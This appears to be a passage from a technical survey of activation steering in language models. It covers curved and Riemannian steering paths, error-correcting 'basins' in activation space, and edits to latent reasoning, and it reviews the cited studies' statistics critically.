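A smooth curve through the average activations for the seven weekdays doesn't show that a model uses the points between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL do. They moved an activation around the weekday ring at a constant speed in layer 2. Llama 3.1's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The output changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28.

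They also computed the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28. Small pushes had the least effect at the seven weekdays, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. To test whether the steps arose only because weekday names are separate tokens, the researchers removed those tokens from the output and measured again. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

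They then looked for something that the gaps between days might represent, such as Tuesday evening between Tuesday and Wednesday. Clock times moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train. A push of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, nor did the weekdays in about 33,000 excerpts of web text.

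The points between weekdays are therefore off-manifold, even though they lie on the fitted curve. Steering along the curve can still work better than steering along a straight line because it passes through the days in order. On the unit circle, straight segments from each day to the next are never more than 0.10 from the arc, so they might work nearly as well. Comparing the two would show how much the curve itself adds.

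### Changing an estimate without changing its spread

Points between the averages make more sense for a continuous quantity. Sarfati and colleagues, whose lists of random numbers were described earlier, tried to raise Llama 3.2's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. They took activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. This raised the predicted mean but also made the predicted numbers much more spread out. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. Following a gradually changing direction, built from a series of linear probes, did the same, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

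An independent reproduction confirmed that both curved methods preserve the spread better than a straight line does. But one supporting measurement, the similarity between interpolated probe directions and trained ones, was much lower than reported, even with the original code.

Natural activations can also produce a wide spread. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's predictions also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path may lead to a state that resembles this uncertainty, but the vector still changed an estimate that it was supposed to leave alone.

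### Choosing which steps are expensive

Manifold steering requires labels for the answers and a decision about their order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, instead learn a measure of distance and look for the shortest path. A Riemannian metric assigns a cost to every small step, which can depend on where the step starts and which way it goes. If π(t) is a path that runs from t = 0 to t = 1, its length is

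L = ∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ · G(π(t)) · π′(t)) dt

where π′ is the velocity and G is a matrix that gives the costs at each point. The path with the lowest total is called a geodesic.

On the weekday circle, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 1.95 long and the arc is 2.69 long. The straight line is the shorter path if all steps count equally, but the arc is shorter if steps off the circle count more than 1.38 times as much as steps along it.

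Several steering methods are special cases of this idea. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, the shortest path is a straight line, as with a steering vector. If G makes steps longer where natural activations are rare, the shortest path follows the fitted curve. If G measures changes in the output probabilities, the shortest path is the kind that Wurgaft and colleagues recovered from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues had already proposed all three metrics, and Oozeer and colleagues add a way to learn G from data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) brings other methods into a similar framework. In flat space, with a Gaussian model of the activations, the framework gives the difference of means, and on a sphere it gives a rotation that keeps the activation's length.

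Oozeer and colleagues train an encoder to turn activations into short codes. The distance between two codes has to match the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the two prompts. The metric is then

G = JᵀJ + εI

where J is the encoder's Jacobian and the small term εI gives every direction some cost. An optimiser starts with points on the straight line and moves them to make the path as short as possible. The encoder needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but no label for each prompt and no order. The tests still used labelled averages as the start and end of each path.

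The table compares the learned metric with a straight line and a labelled curve on the same four tasks. Unnaturalness scores are comparable only within a column.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnaturalness, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Unnaturalness, labelled curve | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Unnaturalness, learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
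| Final probability of target, straight line or labelled curve | 4.9% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Final probability of target, learned metric | 20.2% | 46.7% | 7.4% | 78.5% |

The learned metric gives the most natural path for weekdays and months and the least natural one for letters and ages. It also gives the highest final probabilities, but these depend only on the activation inserted at the end of the path. All three paths end at the average activation for the target, but the learned method inserts all 4,096 numbers of that average, while the other two insert only its 64 PCA components. A straight line that replaced all 4,096 numbers would end at the same activation and give the same final probability. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. When they trained encoders on the 64 components alone, none of the versions they tested steered the model better than a straight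 line.

Here the straight line and the labelled curve replaced the same components, and their scores were almost equal. This suggests that uneven replacement explains part of the curve's larger advantage in Wurgaft and colleagues' results. But neither path steered the model much. On the weekday task, a weekday was the most likely token at fewer than 5% of the points, so any benefit from the curve would have been hard to detect.

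Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact output-based metric for weekdays. Its paths differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. However, both searches started from the straight line, so the paths would agree just as closely if neither had moved far from it.

Unlike weekdays and ages, personalities have no obvious order. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They tested whether distances between activations could be used to predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. In Llama 3.1 8B, distance along the manifold gave the right answer 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for Euclidean distance, 64.3% for whitened distance and 50% for guessing. Steering along the shortest path on the manifold also produced more coherent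 intermediate personas than steering in a straight line, mostly where the two paths were furthest apart. The gain in predicting behaviour is modest, but it suggests that curvature can matter even for concepts without an obvious order.

### Probing the space with circles

A fitted curve describes where activations lie, but not what the next layers do to the space around them. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied this with circular probes. They take an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, and draw the circle

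γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At θ = 0 the circle passes through x. All its points have the same length, so any difference in how the layers treat them comes from their direction. The researchers send the points through one or more layers and measure the closed curve that comes out.

The speed of this output curve shows how far apart neighbouring points end up. Suppose a layer turns (x, y) into (2x, 0.5y). On a circle of radius 1, the speed is 0.5 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1), so the layer compresses the circle around (1, 0) and expands it around (0, 1). Finlayson and colleagues call a stretch of low speed between two peaks a basin. Being a basin is a weaker condition than being an attractor in a looped model, because points in a basin need only spread less than those around them.

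They compared natural activations from web pages and other texts with three kinds of synthetic activation:

- Random directions with realistic lengths.
- Shuffled activations, which take each coordinate from a different natural activation.
- Gaussian activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones.

In most layers of the three models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B), natural activations lay in a region where the layer lengthens activations moderately, surrounded by regions where it lengthens them much more. Random directions fell outside this region. Shuffled and Gaussian activations fell inside it, but many layers shortened them. A layer shortens an activation only if its update points partly against it. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because an unrelated update would be almost at right angles to the activation and would lengthen it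 slightly. For example, an update of length 2 would change an activation's length from 10 to about 10.2.

The change in length alone distinguished natural from Gaussian activations, with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 at each model's best layer. In Llama, the AUROC ranged from 0.555 to 0.983 across the 13 layers reported, but was above 0.8 in ten of them.

Speed along a circle through two activations separated natural activations from synthetic ones, but speed at a single activation didn't. Between two natural activations, the speed usually rises to a peak, which Finlayson and colleagues call a barrier. Two synthetic activations usually share one basin with no barrier. On new pairs, the height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. PCA and whitening couldn't detect this difference because they use only the mean and covariance, which the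 synthetic Gaussian activations share with the natural ones.

As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their length gradually came to grow at a rate similar to that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move unusual activations into regions those layers can handle. The shortening supports this, but some convergence would happen anyway, because every layer adds its own update and the original synthetic vector becomes a smaller part of the total. A normal growth rate also doesn't show that the activation has recovered any particular meaning.

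### Landing in the right basin

If natural activations lie in separate basins, steering may work by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for compliant responses and another for refusals along the steering direction for refusal. They then asked the model a harmless question, why the sky is blue, and moved only the activation of the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations of the following tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin. This example covers only one question, but it shows that steering a single token can be enough to cause a refusal.

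The main test was to make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia at layer 16. Circular probes showed separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with English the largest. This suggests why fixed-strength steering can fail. If activations start at different distances from the Chinese basin, the same push will fall short for some and overshoot for others.

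Their adaptive method therefore chooses the strength for each token. It traces the circle in the Chinese direction and moves the activation to the lowest-speed point of any basin it finds, up to a maximum strength. If the only basin is in the opposite direction, the text is probably already Chinese, and the method does nothing. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, it finds no basin in either direction and uses a fixed strength.

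The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese and how often it belonged to another script. In the remaining cases, it was a neutral token such as punctuation. The researchers tested 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the steering vector, and 10,000 from other web pages.

| How they set the strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other script, Wikipedia | Chinese, other pages | Other script, other pages |
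| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method beats the tuned strength even though it needs tuning data only in the rare cases where it finds no other basin. It closes about 41% of the gap between the tuned and the best possible strength on the other web pages, but only 9% on Wikipedia. Tracing circles at every token takes much more computation than adding a fixed vector.

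The result fits the idea that steering moves activations between basins, but the comparison includes no other rule that adjusts the strength for each token. A simpler rule could move every activation to the same position along the Chinese direction. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from adjusting the strength rather than from finding the basin. The test also checks only the script of the next token, not whether the Chinese text makes sense.

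### Why a push can vanish

Layers that correct errors can protect a model and also undo an intervention. Suppose a single coordinate has basins centred on 0 and 1, and each later layer halves the distance to the nearer centre. If an activation starts at 0 and is pushed to 0.4, four layers bring it back to 0.025. If it is pushed to 0.6, they move it to 0.975. The Jacobian measured at 0 predicts that the push of 0.6 will leave a change of only about 0.04, because it contains no information about the other basin.

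Later layers may remove most of an accidental push, such as noise or a steering vector's movement in irrelevant directions, so that it does little damage. But they can also remove a correction that developers want to keep, unless it is large enough to cross the barrier. A much larger push may overshoot the target.

The results of Gupta and colleagues fit this picture. In Llama 3.1, steering at layer 2 produced steps that became sharper from layer to layer, while steering at layer 28 left few layers to correct the change. A late intervention is therefore more likely to persist, but the model has less computation left to use it.

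Error correction also makes experiments harder to interpret. A small push may have no effect even if the model uses that direction, because the push may not have reached the barrier. Fluent output doesn't show that the steered activation was on-manifold, since later layers may have corrected it. An activation inside a basin can still produce an unreasonable response, as when the model refused to explain why the sky is blue.

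None of these studies tested whether steering along curves or between basins can redirect a long chain of reasoning. They steered towards known endpoints, mostly in models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the tests on calendars, numbers and languages measured only the next token. In a longer solution, later steps can attend to the original question and recompute the old result, even if the intervention worked at first. In some tests, Finlayson and colleagues removed all the preceding text except a start marker to isolate the effect of the feedforward networks. This also removed the information that attention could have used to restore the original content.

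## Intervening on a reasoning path while it unfolds

When researchers steer a model from "Tuesday" to "Friday", they know where the activation should end up. In a chain of reasoning, the correct state depends on both the problem and the step. In the earlier problem about Carmen's crosswords and sudokus, the correct states represent 30, then 40, then 70. If each crossword takes 11 minutes instead of 10, they represent 33, then 40, then 73.

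An edit also alters the states that come after it. In a looped model, its effect can shrink or grow with every loop. Later steps that attend to the original question may undo the edit. If researchers change an intermediate result from 30 to 33 but leave the question unchanged, the model may answer 73, or it may recompute 30 and answer 70.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, argue that a fixed steering vector averages corrections that conflict at different stages of reasoning. For example, if the right correction is (1, 0) while a model looks for an approach and (−1, 0) while it checks its work, the average is (0, 0), which has no effect. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* raises the related objection that a fixed correction disturbs correct steps as readily as wrong ones.

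### Do continuous thoughts resemble written steps?

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to edit hidden reasoning, in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with three to eight billion parameters, and each version used six continuous thoughts. To find out what the thoughts contain, they compared them with activations from the end of each written step on 1,000 GSM8K training problems.

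They report high CKA scores, but they computed them in batches of 64 steps, and small batches inflate CKA. Two unrelated sets of 64 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates score about 0.98. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but only a comparison with mismatched steps would show how much similarity there is beyond that inflation.

A linear map trained to turn thoughts into the activations for written steps raised the cosine similarity by 0.61 compared with leaving the thoughts unchanged. But without centring, a map that always produced the average written step might also raise it a lot. In a third test, vocabulary projection recovered tokens from the matching written step with 38% accuracy. This is well above random guessing, but guessing common tokens would be a harder baseline to beat.

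### Removing, turning and swapping thoughts

Chang and colleagues then changed the thoughts and recorded how often the answer changed. For one edit they turned an early thought towards a target t without changing its length:

z′ = ‖z‖ · slerp(z/‖z‖, t/‖t‖; α)

Here slerp is spherical interpolation, α is the fraction of the angle between z and t to cover, and the target t is the last thought from a similar training problem. If z and t are at right angles, α = 0.1 turns z by 9°. Another edit moves the thought one small step in the gradient direction that makes the correct answer more likely.

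| Change | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards the target | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Use the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

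Keeping the first thought prevents 2.0 of the 10.7 points of changed answers, close to the 1.8 that each of the six thoughts would account for if all mattered equally. This result gives little support to Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the early thoughts are critical.

The swap is the replacement test recommended earlier for checking whether hidden steps affect the answer. Here, the steps hardly affect it. Removing the thoughts changes four times as many answers as swapping them, a result similar to that for the chess model, which needed its thought positions filled but didn't use their contents. Chang and colleagues instead emphasise that 48.3% of the swaps moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If any rise in that answer's probability counts as a move towards it, 48.3% is about what chance would produce.

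Turning the thought did make the target answer about 2.3 times as likely, so the model is sensitive to these positions. Oddly, turning one thought changes twice as many answers as removing all six, so the edit must do something other than remove information. Without comparing it to a turn of equal size in a random direction, it's unclear whether the chosen direction matters.

### Gains with and without the answer key

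Chang and colleagues next tried to raise accuracy with five edits. The gradient edit needs the correct answer, so it can test whether a thought is steerable but can't help with a new problem. The other four need no answer key for the problem at hand:

- Turn the average of the last two thoughts 15% of the way towards the written-step activation that the linear map predicts.
- Turn the second thought 10% of the way towards the last thought of a similar training problem.
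- Move the state 20% of the way towards the average of the model's token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities.
- Move the state so that a learned "energy" falls.

The experiments tested every edit on 24 combinations of model, training method and dataset. Three of the datasets contain arithmetic problems, and the fourth, StrategyQA, contains common-sense questions.

| Edit | Coconut, Qwen3 8B, GSM8K (50.4% unedited) | CODI, Qwen3 8B, GSM8K (62.1% unedited) | Range of gains, all 24 | Average gain |
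| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map | 51.9% | 63.5% | 0.7–1.5 | 1.2 |
| Similar problem | 51.6% | 62.5% | 0.4–1.5 | 1.0 |
| Token vectors | 51.0% | 62.8% | 0.4–1.2 | 0.9 |
| Energy | 51.4% | 62.6% | 0.4–1.4 | 1.0 |
| Gradient, with the correct answer | 52.2% | 62.9% | 0.4–1.8 | 1.1 |

Every edit helped in every combination, which would be unlikely if the effects were pure noise. But the edit that uses the correct answer should have helped far more than the others, and it didn't. Five very different edits produced nearly the same gain, which suggests a shared cause. A small random turn might produce that gain too.

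The individual gains are also small. One point on GSM8K is 13 problems, and if 5% of the answers switched between right and wrong at random, accuracy would typically change by about 0.6 points in either direction. For Coconut on Qwen3 8B, the accuracies from tuning the edits are identical to the final test accuracies, so the researchers may have tuned on the test set. They kept the same settings for the other models and datasets, so this problem doesn't affect those results.

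### An energy that falls at every step

The energy comes from a small network H that Chang and colleagues trained on the sequence of states from the last token of the question to the first token of the answer. For each pair of neighbouring states, the loss is

max(0, γ − (H(x(t)) − H(x(t+1))))

which is zero only if the energy falls by at least the margin γ. After training, it fell at every step in 99.0% of sequences. Chang and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is an orderly descent towards the answer and not a random walk.

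H could do this by depending only on the step number. For example, if the state at step k is (k, noise), then H = −k falls at every step, whether the answer is right, wrong or meaningless. The step-number probes by Sun and colleagues and the PCA plots by Duraipandian and colleagues showed that real activations contain this kind of information.

To test whether the energy merely tracks a thought's position, researchers could assemble a sequence from different problems, with the first thought from one, the second from another, and so on. If the energy still falls, it is tracking position. They could also compare the energy of right and wrong solutions at the same step. Without such tests, they can't rule out that lowering the energy only makes a state look like a later step. The average gain of 1.0 points is no larger than the gain from edits that don't use the energy.

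### Pulling a solution back to an average path

Besides predicting correctness, Sun and colleagues used their measurements to correct solutions written by the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. They took correct solutions to GSM8K training problems, recorded the final-layer activation before each "Step" marker and reduced it to 128 dimensions with PCA. They call the sequence of averages μ(j), one for each step j, the ideal trajectory.

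While the model solves a new problem, they compute its distance from the ideal at each step:

δ(j) = ‖z(j) − μ(j)‖

They also keep a running total of these distances and use separate data to set a tolerance for each step. If the current distance or the total exceeds the tolerance, they move the activation towards μ(j), but only along the 32 directions with the most variance. The method can intervene several times in one solution and leaves typical states unchanged.

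Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps, which implies 13 more correct answers out of 171. On problems with seven steps, it rose from 67.7% to 75.4%, which implies 5 more out of 65. The effect was close to zero on problems with five steps or fewer. If accuracy on all other problems stayed the same, the gain over the whole test set of 1,319 problems is 1.4 points. At least 97% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct.

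Sun and colleagues also tried simpler interventions, either on every problem or only on the 12.3% for which the predictor forecast a wrong answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Intervention | On every problem | Only when the predictor expects an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert another "Step" marker | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| Insert "Wait, let me double check" | −30.5 | −0.7 |
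| Steer away from the region where solutions end | +0.4 | +0.8 |

Knowing when to intervene therefore matters a great deal, while the ideal trajectory may add only about half a point over a well-timed marker.

The ideal trajectory is also the same for every problem. Suppose the correct states at step 3 are (5, 1) for one problem and (5, −1) for another, and the second coordinate holds a number from the problem. The ideal trajectory then passes through their average, (5, 0). A solution to the first problem that has drifted to (2, 1) should return to (5, 1), but a correction towards the average also erases part of the number. Like a fixed vector, the average path can't supply a missing intermediate result. Comparing it with the average path of incorrect solutions as a target would show whether it matters that the target comes from correct solutions.

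To control length, they steered with the average difference between the state before a step and the state before the answer marker. Fewer than 1% of solutions got stuck in loops at strengths up to 0.5, but looping set in at about 0.8. The direction also transferred to harder problems without retuning. Subtracting it, which prolongs solutions, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine problems.

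### Replaying corrections from earlier attempts

STIR, a method from Shi and colleagues, stores many corrections and chooses among them as the model writes. To build them, it samples several solutions to each training problem and rewards those that are correct and short. At each paragraph break, it averages the activations of the more successful attempts and, separately, those of the less successful ones. The difference between the two averages is a correction vector, which STIR stores with the less successful average. It also stores the more successful average, paired with an instruction to do nothing.

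When the model reaches a paragraph break in a new problem, STIR looks for similar stored states. It tries the most promising corrections for a few tokens and scores each one on whether it makes the model more confident and how well it worked in training. If no correction scores high enough, STIR leaves the activation unchanged. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring one, with a strength that depends on the score.

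The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. The methods compared include self-consistency (the majority vote described earlier) and SEAL, which adds a fixed vector.

| Model | Unsteered | Self-consistency | SEAL | STIR | STIR's gain on the three largest benchmarks | Change in tokens with STIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 51.9% | 55.9% | 45.2% | 53.7% | 0.4 points | −1% |
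| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 70.9% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 77.7% | 3.1 points | −11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.9% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 53.4% | 2.3 points | −35% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 54.0% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 1.4 points | −22% |

The averages give three small mathematics competitions the same weight as the larger benchmarks. Scores move in steps of five points on the two AIME sets and 3.3 points on AMC, which suggests that each AIME set has only 20 problems and AMC only 30. For the 3B model, nine extra correct answers on these three sets account for 6.4 points of the 7.5-point gain in the average, so the gains on the larger benchmarks are a better guide.

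The results also depend on the strength setting. When it was raised from 0.75 to 1.0, three of the four models had lower average accuracy than without steering, although Shi and colleagues describe the range from 0.75 to 1.25 as reliable.

The best evidence for STIR comes from removing parts of the method. On MATH-500, the 7B DeepSeek model scored 85.2% unsteered and 88.0% with STIR. It scored 83.0% when randomly sampled corrections replaced those built from the contrast between good and bad attempts, and 81.0% without the trial run of a few tokens. Both scores are below the unsteered one, so intervening alone doesn't explain the gain. The trial runs add only 1% to 5% to the number of tokens. With STIR, the DeepSeek models still write thousands of tokens on competition problems, although the title might suggest that their reasoning becomes silent.

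### Following a learned score

Another way to adapt the correction is to learn a score for reasoning quality and push each activation in the direction that raises it. Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026), in *GeoSteer*, had gpt-oss-20b write good and flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and rate each partial solution from 0 to 1. They trained a variational autoencoder to compress the activations into codes z, and a function R to predict the rating from a code. The update to an activation h is

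h′ = h + β · g/‖g‖, with g = Jᵀ∇R(z)

where J is the encoder's Jacobian and β the strength. The direction can change at every token because g depends on the current activation.

They report the results for six models in a Japanese conference paper, *潜在多様体に基づく中間推論のステアリング* (2026):

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 42.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 73.0% | 73.8% |
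| Qwen3, 0.6B | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 82.3% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 90.6% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 90.7% | 91.4% |

Only the gain for the 1.7B model is statistically significant. The researchers tried 8 to 11 strengths per model and report the best result for each, so the 4B model lost at least 1.7 points at every strength they tried.

GPT-4o preferred the steered solutions more often in all six models. But its instructions made the final answer the most important criterion, so its preferences don't separately measure the quality of the steps. For most models, the steering strength that gave the best preference score differed from the one that gave the best accuracy. The learned score hardly differed between solutions with right and wrong answers, which may explain why raising it improved accuracy so little. Lv and colleagues, whose training reward is described in an earlier section,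 used the same kind of compressed space to train the model instead of editing activations.

*Latent Reward Steering* (2026) learns to score every token using sparse autoencoder features, with final correctness as the only training signal. The token-level scores allow corrections to target the places where reasoning starts to go wrong. Correct solutions generally received higher scores across the datasets tested. Such a score is a better basis for steering than one that ignores correctness, but it can predict errors without showing how to repair them.

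### Triggering a single operation

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) targeted something smaller, the next operation in a written solution. They mainly studied how Microsoft's Phi-4 solves the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for a short route through a set of cities. They sorted the model's layer-17 activations into 50 clusters and labelled each one from the surrounding text, for example as computing a distance. For each operation, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over the tokens in its cluster and added the result to the model's activations.

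The table shows the change from the unsteered model. "Nearest-neighbour routes" always go to the closest unvisited city.

| Injected operation | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | Number of routes tried | First distance calculation | Words about checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the nearest neighbour | +56% | +72% | 74% earlier | +104% |
| Generate a route | +5% | +144% | 76% earlier | +25% |
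| Compute a distance | +22% | +37% | 87% earlier | +199% |
| Compare and verify | +38% | +44% | 63% earlier | +655% |

Each behaviour in the table responds most strongly to the operation with the matching label. But most vectors also change other behaviour considerably. Each number is the largest effect found across six layers and several strengths.

Lippl and colleagues found a more selective effect using two vectors built from a simple task, one for naming the first point of a path and one for naming the last. They injected one of these vectors while Phi-4 was working on a travelling salesperson problem, just after it had mentioned a route. The "first" vector made the model mention the first city more often but not the last, and the "last" vector did the reverse. Each vector acts as a control for the other, so a general disturbance can't explain the result.

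Vectors could also be combined. In Llama 3 8B, adding the vector for recognising the end of a path to the vector for comparing rewards let the model find the most rewarding endpoint almost as well as it did with worked examples. The same approach failed in some of the other models. Vectors taken from competition mathematics also made Phi-4 try more routes. These measures describe the model's behaviour but don't show whether its final route is shorter.

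### Editing the thought or what later steps read

An edit can also fail because it is in the wrong place. Attention accesses earlier positions only through keys and values, which the model computes at each layer and caches. A position's key determines how strongly later positions attend to it, and its value is the information they receive. Changing a continuous thought after the model has processed it doesn't change its cached keys and values, so the edit has to pass through another step before it can influence the answer.

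Small exploratory experiments with a one-billion-parameter CODI model compared the two places. The steering vectors were differences between the average thoughts at two positions, such as the first and the fifth. Adding them to the thoughts and running one more latent step generally lowered accuracy. At later positions, this had about the same effect as substituting random vectors.

Adding the corresponding differences to the cached keys and values sometimes raised accuracy above the unsteered model's. Six differences did so at a strength of 0.5, and four others at −1. But most did worse than random substitutions, and higher strengths lowered accuracy. With so many combinations, some would probably beat the baseline by chance. The experiments suggest that intervening on the cache is worth testing, but they don't establish a method that works.

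### An evaluation protocol

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering in random directions at a fixed strength slightly raised accuracy on three benchmarks. A test of an intervention on reasoning should therefore include the following checks.

1. Compare the edit with random directions. Use the same norm, layer, steps and number of interventions, and for a rotation use the same angle. With 19 random directions, a useless edit would still come first about once in 20 tests, so use more for a stricter test.

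2. Give every method the same amount of computation, including trial runs and discarded attempts. He and colleagues raised the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from 36.8% to 74.8%, but the average output grew from 66 to 651 tokens. An ordinary step-by-step prompt reached 77.4% with 694 tokens, so it is the fairer comparison.

3. As with measurements of a path, tune on separate problems and test on unseen tasks without retuning. Include tasks unrelated to the target. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tuning the strength of random directions for one task lowered average accuracy across 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points.

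4. Count the answers that the edit corrects and those that it spoils. When Sun and colleagues inserted a "Step" marker at predicted errors, they corrected 26 answers and spoiled 14. If the marker were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Check fluency and other abilities as well, for which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides an evaluation suite.

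5. Record the path after the edit and compare it with a prediction made in advance. Jafari and colleagues found that steering can shift a path's position while leaving some aspects of its movement intact, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning changed as planned. In Carmen's problem, an edit that replaces 30 with 33 should leave the state for 40 alone, change the later state from 70 to 73 and produce the answer 73. If the answer changes but the later state still represents 70, the edit has bypassed the step it was meant to correct.
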